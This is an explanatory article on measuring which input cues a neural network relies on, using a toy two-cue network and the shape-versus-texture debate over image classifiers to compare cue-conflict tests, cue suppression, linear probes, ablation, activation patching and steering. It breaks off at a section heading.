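# Input cue-conflict tests and internal causal interventions as evidence of which features a neural network relies on

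## What it means for a network to rely on a cue, and where that can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, such as the label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Nobody writes down the rule that the network should follow. The trained network follows some rule that fits the examples, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which one.

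A *cue* is a property of the input, such as an object's shape, colour or position, that can help predict the answer. It is hardest to tell which cue a network relies on when the examples fit several rules at once. Suppose every square in a training set is red and every circle is blue. A network that learned to go by shape and one that learned to go by colour will both label every example correctly. Both will also do well on new examples from the same source, because the squares there are red too. The same problem arises when an agent learns to run mazes in which the reward always lies near one corner.

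Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, arrange all combinations of colour and shape in a grid and train a network only on the diagonal, where each colour always goes with the same shape. Either cue alone is then enough for 100% accuracy on the training images, so only off-diagonal images, where the cues point to different labels, can show which cue the network learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test that labels the off-diagonal images once by each cue and computes the network's accuracy under each labelling. Accuracy should be high for the cue the network learned and near chance for any other.

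This general problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how arbitrary choices in training can leave a model's performance on familiar data unchanged but alter its performance in a new domain. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, and *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) draws the same conclusion. The quantity to measure is *reliance*, the degree to which changing a cue while keeping everything else fixed changes the network's output.

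### Activations and sites

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes new ones, and these intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. A language model first splits its text into short units called tokens, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" to mean the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. The last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A *site* is any place where a researcher reads or changes activations, such as a whole layer, a token position, a channel (one of the parallel maps that an image network computes) or a direction (a weighted combination of several activations).

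A claim about reliance can rest on either of two kinds of evidence. A *behavioural attribution* draws only on inputs and outputs, and so treats the network as a black box. An *internal attribution* draws on reading or changing activations. Four methods supply most of the internal evidence:

- Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a cue from the activations at a site, and leaves the network itself alone.
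- Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input.
- Activation patching replaces the activations at a site with those that the same network computed on another input.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations in order to push the output towards or away from some behaviour.

Lincroft and colleagues sort such techniques into observational ones, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses. The division is sound, but "uses" covers two claims, so it is better to distinguish three in all. A cue is *present* at a site if some procedure can recover it from the activations there. If a linear probe can do so, the cue is *decodable*, whether or not the network uses it. A cue is *able to affect* the output at a site if changing the activations that carry it there changes the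 output. A cue is *normally used* if differences in the cue change the output on the inputs the network actually receives.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long needed similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information an internal state carries, the format of that information, and its actual causal use. Their term "usable" is weaker than "able to affect", because information counts as usable if some suitable reader could extract it, even if the system contains no such reader.

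### A network with two cues

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far these claims can come apart. Its input has a shape *s* and a colour *c*, each either +1 or −1. Three hidden units copy them:

h1 = s, h2 = c, h3 = c.

The output is a single score,

z = 2h1 + h2 + 0h3,

and the answer is the sign of z. (With only two answers one logit is enough: the probability of the answer +1 is 1/(1 + e^−z).) In training, shape and colour always agreed, and the right answer was their common value. The network gets every training example right, with z = 3 when both cues are +1 and z = −3 when both are −1.

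Substituting the inputs gives z = 2s + c. Flipping the colour with shape fixed changes z by 2, and flipping the shape with colour fixed changes it by 4, so the network relies on colour half as much as on shape when the output measured is the score. It does not rely on colour at all for its answer, because 2s always outweighs c. Researchers therefore need to specify which output they mean when they report how much a network relies on a cue.

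Whether a network counts as relying on a feature depends on which inputs are considered. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines reliance by averaging the model's output over the suspect feature while holding the core features fixed. The model relies on the suspect feature if its output differs from this average with positive probability. Suppose shape is the core feature. If all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, the average of z for a given shape is 2s, the actual score differs from it by c, and the network relies on colour. If only the training inputs occur, each shape comes with one colour, so the average equals z and the network does not count as relying on colour. *LUCID* (2026), which measures a feature's importance by replacing it with values that fit the rest of the input, states the same limit. If the other features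 fully determine the one in question, the replacement introduces no variation and the measured importance is zero. Testing for reliance on colour therefore requires combinations absent from training, such as a blue square.

### Changing the input

A *cue-conflict test* uses inputs on which two cues point to different answers and records which cue the output follows. In the toy network z = 2s + c, where s is shape and c is colour, setting s = +1 and c = −1 gives a score of 1, and reversing the signs gives −1, so the answer follows shape both times. Over all four inputs, the network's accuracy is 100% by shape and 50% by colour. This agrees with a result of Scimeca and colleagues that a network which follows one cue perfectly must score exactly at chance on every other. The accuracies would be the same for z = 2s, which ignores colour, and for z = 1.01s + c, which gives colour almost as much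 weight as shape. The test therefore ranks the cues but does not measure how much the losing cue contributes.

A *cue-suppression test* weakens or removes one cue and measures how much performance falls. Suppose the two cues agree, both at +1. Setting colour to 0, as if the picture were grey, lowers the score from 3 to 2 and the probability of the right answer from about 95% to 88%, but the network still answers correctly. Setting shape to 0 instead lowers the score to 1, and the network is still correct because colour alone now decides the answer. Removing either cue leaves accuracy unchanged because the other cue is enough to give the right answer, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network relies on neither. The conflict test could not have shown that each cue can make up for the other's absence, because shape is never missing from its inputs.

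Changing inputs can thus provide some evidence about a network's internal processing, but the inference is less certain when the changed inputs are unnatural. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs that reportedly keep striking when worms are replaced with cardboard cut-outs that have a worm's general shape and movement. One may infer that prey capture depends only on what the cut-outs and the worms have in common, unless the frogs use some other mechanism in such an unnatural setting. An input with shape 0 is unnatural in the same way. The toy network's formula still applies to it, but a larger network is not guaranteed to process an input unlike any in its training by the rule it normally follows.

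### Reading and changing the hidden units

A linear probe can decode colour perfectly from h3, because the sign of h3 gives the colour on every input. Yet setting h3 to −1, 0 or 1,000 does not change z, because the output weight on h3 is zero. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a similar network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the third, so a probe reads both quantities without error, but the output takes its value entirely from a different unit. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, write that successful probing suggests features "can potentially be used" by later computation, but the computation of z does not use the colour information in h3.

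The correlation between cues that hid the network's rule from someone observing only its outputs can also mislead a researcher who probes its internal activations. Although h1 encodes only shape, a probe for colour on h1 is perfectly accurate if the researcher trains and tests it only on inputs where the cues agree. Its accuracy falls to 50% over all four inputs.

Ablation gives better evidence because it intervenes on the network. Setting h2 to 0 on the agreeing input lowers z from 3 to 2, just as removing colour from the input did, because colour reaches the score only through h2. The answer does not change, but this doesn't prove that h2 played no part in producing it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that a behaviour may survive an intervention because it was overdetermined, and here shape alone was enough to produce the answer. Ablating h1 instead makes the score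 equal c, so the answer then depends on colour.

In activation patching, we run the network on an input with c = −1, save the value h2 = −1, and insert it while the network processes the agreeing input. The score z falls from 3 to 1. This is twice the effect of ablating the same unit, because ablation removes the colour whereas patching supplies the opposite colour. If both cues in the other input are −1, the patch still lowers z to 1, but a researcher who did not know the wiring could not tell whether h2 had carried over colour or shape. Using an input that differs only in colour removes this ambiguity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role more generally, since an intervention can establish that a component matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what it does.

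Patching h3 does not change the output. Lincroft and colleagues, writing for non-experts, say an unchanged output is a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. The toy network shows another possibility, which is that the information is at the patched site but nothing downstream uses it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes steering as h + αv, where v is a direction in the activations and α sets the strength of the push. If v points along h2 and α is −4, then on the agreeing input h2 becomes −3, z becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer flips. So the colour unit can overturn the answer. But h2 is always +1 or −1 on a real input, and colour never changes the answer on any input with both cues.

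### One network, several quantities

The results are consistent with one another, though a careless report would make them seem contradictory. Every test below except the conflict test starts from the input with both cues at +1.

| Test | Score z | Answer | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, s = +1 and c = −1 | 1 | follows shape | which cue prevails |
| Colour set to 0 in the input | 3 → 2 | unchanged | loss when colour is missing |
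| Shape set to 0 in the input | 3 → 1 | unchanged | what colour can do alone |
| Probe for colour on h3 | 3 | unchanged | whether colour is recoverable |
| h2 ablated | 3 → 2 | unchanged | contribution of one unit |
| h2 patched from c = −1 | 3 → 1 | unchanged | effect of the opposite colour at one unit |
| −4 added to h2 | 3 → −1 | flips | effect of a value no input produces |

Whether the toy network uses colour depends on what "use" means. Colour is present at h2 and h3, but it can affect the output only at h2. The network normally uses it for the score but not for the answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest that a study should state whether its main claim concerns a system's behaviour, its algorithm and representations, or the parts that implement them, and the toy network supports their suggestion.

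A small change in the wiring shows why neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Let the score be z = 2h1 + ½h2 + ½h3. Since h2 and h3 both equal c, the score is still 2s + c, and every test on the input, including suppression, gives the same result as before. This is a simple example of Barez and colleagues' warning that identical behaviour can conceal different computations. The previously idle h3 now contributes to the score. Ablating h2 therefore lowers z by half a point instead of a whole one, and patching it brings z down to 2 instead of 1; a researcher must patch h2 and h3 together to recover the full effect of colour. Adding −4 to h2 leaves z at 1, so the answer no longer flips, although the network's reliance on colour has not changed.

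## Testing reliance by changing the input

Flipping a cue in the toy network only required changing a sign. Photographs can't be changed so simply, so a researcher who wants to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another has to make a new image. Much of the dispute over what image classifiers rely on is about how well researchers have made these images.

The best-known set of cue-conflict images dates from 2018. The common view then was that convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, recognise an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape. But these networks could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether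 shape or texture mattered more. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings, and networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But a network trained on photographs may fail on such pictures simply because they are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that contained both cues and still statistically resembled natural images.

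### The 2018 cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no very distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because if a network can't recognise elephant skin by itself, its failure to follow elephant skin in a conflict isn't evidence of which features it relies on.

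They then combined the two sets by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another while roughly keeping the first picture's layout. For example, combining a picture of a cat with a patch of elephant skin produces a cat covered in elephant skin. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in all. They excluded the 80 pictures whose shape and texture classes matched from the analysis, because these contained no conflict.

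The four networks were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the researchers mapped the networks' answers onto the 16 classes of the test. Ten people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

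The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Here n_s is the number of pictures that the network or person assigned to the shape's class, and n_t is the number assigned to the texture's class. The score ignores all other answers. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks followed texture more often than shape. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the cat in elephant skin, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

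A cue-conflict test changes the cue itself, so the researcher controls the cause of any difference in the answers. It needs no access to the network's activations, so it also works on people and would work on a closed model. The test can be used beyond pictures, for instance on an agent in a maze at a square where two cues indicate different turns.

The score also changes with training roughly as a measure of reliance should. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. They made the training and test pictures with different style-transfer algorithms, but the retrained network was still more familiar with repainted pictures than the ordinary one was. *Adopting a human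 developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses the test, computing the same ratio and usually reporting the median over classes.

### What else the pictures contained

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the test's design. First, the "texture" included colour and pieces of contour that style transfer carried over with the surface pattern, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised the outline of one small bottle within the texture. Second, the shape occupied only part of the picture, while the texture covered all of it, including the background. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

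The toy network illustrates the objection about quantity. Its score is z = 2s + c. In an ordinary conflict, where shape s is +1 and colour c is −1, the score is +1 and the answer follows shape. If colour is three times its usual strength in the test picture, c is −3. The score is then −1 and the answer follows colour, although the network's weights have not changed.

Wolff and Wolff (2022) got a similar result in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* when they replaced the textured background of the 2018 pictures with white. In some versions they also shrank the object, which reduces its surface area faster than the length of its outline. The results below come from one ResNet-50. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all pictures that the network classified by shape.

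| Change to the pictures | Shape bias | Answered by shape or texture | Answered by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| Background made white | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

Clearing the background was enough to turn a strong preference for texture into a preference for shape. Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial images in which they controlled the size of every colour, shape and texture. The networks preferred features that occupied more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed the order of preference.

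Other researchers found the same direction of change but not always the same size. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background in steps and borrowed a procedure from research on children. They compared a network's activations for one picture with those for two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and counted how often the shape match was closer. This share rose for every network as the background faded, but for the standard ResNet-50 it rose from 2% to only slightly above half. A ResNet-50 with random weights also scored as rather strongly shape-biased, although it had learned nothing, so closeness of activations isn't by itself evidence of a learned preference.

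*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures raised scores on the original test. The masking left the shape information intact, so a network's shape bias may rise because texture has less influence, even if the network recognizes shape no better.

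Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated part of this with a control experiment in which they filled plain silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference from their own result to the silhouettes' lack of contours inside the object, such as the line between a leg and a body, which style transfer preserves. If they are right, the control reduced the excess texture in the original pictures but also removed too much of the objects' shape.

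### Taking cues away one at a time

Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression because they concluded that forcing a choice between cues was the wrong approach. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 classes and disrupted one cue at a time. For global shape, the arrangement of an object's large parts, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to keep edges sharp. For colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

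Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the damaged pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, for people and for some of the 12 networks. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and the version here uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

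| Accuracy retained | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues infer that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows are the best evidence that the architecture does not fix this dependence, since only the training recipe differs between them. Burgert and colleagues also caution that modern recipes often train on images with pieces cut out or altered, which may simply have prepared the network for shuffled patches.

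The contradiction with the 2018 study is smaller than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with *global* shape, and a network that keeps 83% of its accuracy after a 3-by-3 shuffle evidently doesn't rely much on global arrangement. They also accepted that a texture may contain small shapes, as the picture of many bottles does, so part of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would have counted as texture in 2018. The remaining disagreement is whether networks depend more on small contours or on fine surface pattern, and the 2018 pictures were not designed to separate these.

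The new figures do not settle that narrower question, because the two kinds of damage were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with image statistics, and by these measures the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The percentages come from different scales and are not strictly comparable. Still, a network might retain 80% of its accuracy after texture smoothing either because it hardly needs texture or because about half the texture remains.

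Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges to the picture. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines on intact photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on the pictures with lines and 0.07 on fully shuffled ones, so the lines account for a large part of the loss from shuffling, but not all of it. The newer ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffling, so the lines alone barely lowered its score. Comparing the two networks' losses from shuffling therefore reflects both their reliance on shape and their tolerance of grid lines.

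The choice of photographs also matters. Most of the 800 were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and the task had only 16 broad classes. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of the original after texture smoothing and 24% after local shape disruption. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. But texture became considerably more important when the network had to tell many similar classes apart, and it was unusually important for some classes, including a breed of retriever and the American alligator.

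Suppression works even where nobody could build a sensible cue conflict. It is hard to imagine a useful picture with the shape of one skin lesion and the texture of another, but it is easy to convert a photo of a lesion to grey. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on images from several fields and found that removing colour reduced performance most in medical networks, while smoothing texture reduced it most in networks for aerial and satellite images. These results cast doubt on the claim that convolutional networks prefer one cue regardless of the task.

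### Problems with the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, accept several criticisms of the cue-conflict pictures and add two about how shape bias is calculated. One is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

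When Wolff and Wolff shrank the object from 50% to 25% of its size, shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the share of pictures that the network classified by shape fell from 50% to 38%. The ratio rose only because the share classified by texture fell by a larger proportion. Anyone who used shape bias to track progress would have wrongly concluded that the network had become better at recognizing shapes.

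The other complaint is that the test restricts which answers count. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test considers only 16 groups of them. If a network's first three choices are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat" and may credit the network with recognising a cat's shape. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 30% under the restricted list, but only 4% and 21% when all labels counted.

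The restriction to 16 options distorts the ratio more for some networks than for others. By their figures, it changes an ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias by only a few points, but it lowers the score from 90% to 74% for one network that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors. The short list is partly justified because the people tested in 2018 had only 16 options, and comparing them with a network choosing among 1,000 would have been unfair in another way.

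More seriously, many of the pictures are hard to read. Geirhos and colleagues admitted this in a footnote, and Kim and colleagues measured it by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict pictures. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

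The human score of 95.9% may partly reflect illegible textures, since people can hardly answer by a texture they can't identify. In another control experiment from 2018, people told to ignore shape and click on the texture still gave a substantial number of shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard people find it to ignore shape. Illegible textures would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

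### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry. A shape picture shows only the object's contours, in white on black. A texture picture consists of rearranged patches from inside the object, with no outline left. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87%, and their agreement rose to 0.98 and 0.80. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing among all labels, averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures.

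The new score drops the all-or-nothing count. For each picture it takes the rank r of the correct class in the network's full list of answers and averages the reciprocals over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r.

A correct first choice contributes 1, a correct second choice ½, and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. Shape and texture have separate sensitivities, and a researcher can still calculate a ratio from the two.

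On this measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores almost equally for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), although it is heavily texture-biased on the conflict pictures. The adversarially trained network with the 74% shape bias scores only 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture. It is therefore worse at recognising shapes than the ordinary network, despite its much stronger shape bias in the conflict test.

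That comparison is a good reason to report the two sensitivities separately. But the dataset measures how well a network uses each cue alone, as when shape was set to 0 in the toy network and colour decided the answer. It isn't a conflict test, because none of its pictures contains two cues that disagree. Kim and colleagues maintain that it still evaluates preference, and more precisely, because it shows which information a network can exploit in pure form. However, a network might recognise both cues equally well alone and still follow texture whenever they conflict. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, so a difference between the two sensitivities may partly reflect how hard hourglasses are to recognise compared with strawberries. The white contours on black also resemble the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues distrusted in 2018. Kim and colleagues reply that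 recognition rates are now far higher, which shows that the problem is smaller, though it may remain.

They criticize Burgert and colleagues' suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still depending on a ratio. The bilateral filter does leave some texture behind, which supports the first criticism. The second seems weaker to me, because dividing by a network's original accuracy differs from dividing shape answers by texture answers, and Burgert and colleagues publish the original accuracies.

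Kim and colleagues also compared the tests on 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Some of the training methods should strengthen reliance on shape, and REFINED-BIAS showed a significant shift towards shape in all four groups where Kim and colleagues expected one. The original conflict test showed this shift in only one of the groups, and showed a significant shift towards texture in another. For the networks trained with shape-promoting pictures, neither Burgert and colleagues' test nor Tartaglini and colleagues' test showed the expected shift. However, these expectations rest on Kim and colleagues' own view of what the training should do. For example, they count it as a fault in the conflict test that adversarial training raised its shape score, because such training aims at robustness, but a training method can change which cue a network uses whatever its purpose.

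### A defence of the original finding

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, still defends the conclusion that convolutional networks favor texture, but criticizes both kinds of picture, the 2018 ones for their textured backgrounds and the suppressed ones for what the suppression leaves behind. Kayyam trained small networks to separate squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so that either cue alone solved the task, and kept the texture inside the object. The networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. Tests with one cue at a time agreed with this result, since the networks did better on texture alone than on shape alone.

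Kayyam explains the wider disagreement by distinguishing sensitivity to shape from dominance of shape when cues compete. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* goes further in its abstract, arguing that apparent shape bias typically reflects local fragments of an object and not its overall structure. This fits Burgert and colleagues' figures quite well, since a 6-by-6 shuffle hurt the standard ResNet-50 much more than a 3-by-3 one.

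The experiment is cleaner than its predecessors, but its networks were trained on stripes and dots. A filled shape also has many texture pixels and few outline pixels, so if Wolff and Wolff are right that preference follows the number of pixels, a different pair of stimuli might reverse the result. Kayyam also holds that the bias comes from the architecture and that better data will not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded the opposite after training on their repainted ImageNet raised the share of choices an unchanged architecture made by shape from 22% to 81%. Kayyam answers that such training changes behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact.

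### What an input test licenses

If a network follows texture in most conflict pictures, this shows only that texture outweighed shape in those pictures, at those cue strengths. Shape may still have had nearly as much influence each time. Researchers can learn more from the same pictures by reporting the numbers of shape answers (n_s), texture answers (n_t) and other answers separately, and by varying the strength of one cue until the answers switch. The strength at which they switch is more informative than a single ratio because it shows how far the ranking depends on the way the pictures were made.

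A loss of accuracy is the informative result in a suppression test, but it shows only that the network needed something the procedure destroyed. Controls like the grid-line experiment help to separate the effect of losing the cue from the effect of other damage. If accuracy doesn't fall, the cue may be unimportant, the suppression may have been too mild, or another cue may have taken over. For example, people kept 97% of their accuracy when the global arrangement was shuffled, but this doesn't show that they make no use of it.

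Both tests depend on unnatural inputs. Better images can reduce this weakness but probably not remove it, and each fix so far has made the images unnatural in a different way. White backgrounds removed surplus texture but made the outline stand out more than it does in most scenes. Shuffling kept the texture but introduced false edges, and pure contours brought back the unfamiliar line drawing. A result deserves more confidence when several kinds of images with different faults produce it than when only one does.

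Input tests cannot show where in a network a cue has its effect. A network that never computes shape can give the same answers to every picture as one that computes shape in a middle layer but does not use it in the last layer. The second case is plausible, since Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that shape features are present in the deeper layers of networks that do not consistently use them to classify. Kayyam's claim that retraining leaves the mechanism intact is also about activations, so testing it requires access to them.

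## Linear probes and cues that are encoded but unused

To find out whether a network that follows texture still encodes shape, researchers have to read its activations, usually with a linear probe. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but high accuracy doesn't establish that the network relies on the decoded cue. A decodable cue may go unused, as the toy network's idle unit h3 showed, and a network can also use a cue that a linear probe hardly detects.

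### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an object's colour is decodable from a certain layer. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on images of known colour, and saves the list of activations h that each image produces at that layer. A separate classifier then learns to predict the colour from h. A linear probe computes

scores = Wh + b,

where W has one row of weights for each colour and b has one constant for each, and it predicts the colour with the highest score. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new images and compares it with chance, which is one in eight if eight colours are equally common.

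A probe can take shortcuts, as the network can. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed models that answer questions about diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. In pilot runs, some probes were nearly perfect because they output whatever colour was in their patch of the picture, without identifying the shape or arrow in question. The researchers solved this by adding diagrams that lacked the target, for which the right answer was "absent".

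### What to compare the accuracy with

If the activations preserve everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, including tasks the network never performs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared, so every "cat" might be labelled a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

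| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The main argument for linear probes is that they memorise less, although even the linear one here memorised a good deal.

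Another common control is to probe a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's basic word vectors into an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The trained layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that its probe depended less on recognising individual words.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on random labels, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A layer that makes word identity easy to read also helps with the control task, and that ease is a property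 of the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which penalises memorising without a separate control task.

Researchers can also design a control for a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will yield the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing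 scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

A probe that passes such controls shows that a weighted sum of the activations at the site can extract the cue, or something closely correlated with it, but not that the network relies on the cue.

### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy gave the classic demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had probed such networks for properties like the tense of the main verb and treated successful probes as a clue to how the networks did the task. Ravichander and colleagues built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They compared networks trained on this set with networks trained on an ordinary sample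 of the same size.

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property was useful in training. For one typical architecture, a probe for tense scored 82.8% when tense was useless in training and 82.9% when it was useful, with chance at 50%. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 78.8% and 79.5% in the same two conditions.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. The networks started with embeddings already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same architecture. This was still above chance, and again depended little on whether tense was useful for the task.

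In a further experiment, networks decided whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded it less well, so spare capacity seems to be part of why networks keep such information.

The networks trained on ordinary sentences may have used tense, but probe accuracy could not have shown whether they did.

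*Representation Is Not Reliance*, from a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a similar result for images. The method starts with a network that learned a visual shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but is unrelated to the task. An automated search finds groups of image regions that the network represents alike, and these candidate shortcut concepts are tracked from layer to layer. The method then looks for the same concepts, defined by the same example regions, in a second network trained without the shortcut. The concepts were still separable in the second network, and they became predictive again when the images once more paired the shortcut with the label. The second network therefore encoded the patterns although its training had given it no reason to rely on them. In the first network, weakening the image regions that carried the shortcut changed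 the network's reliance on it, which is evidence that comparing representations could not have provided.

### Shape in networks that follow texture

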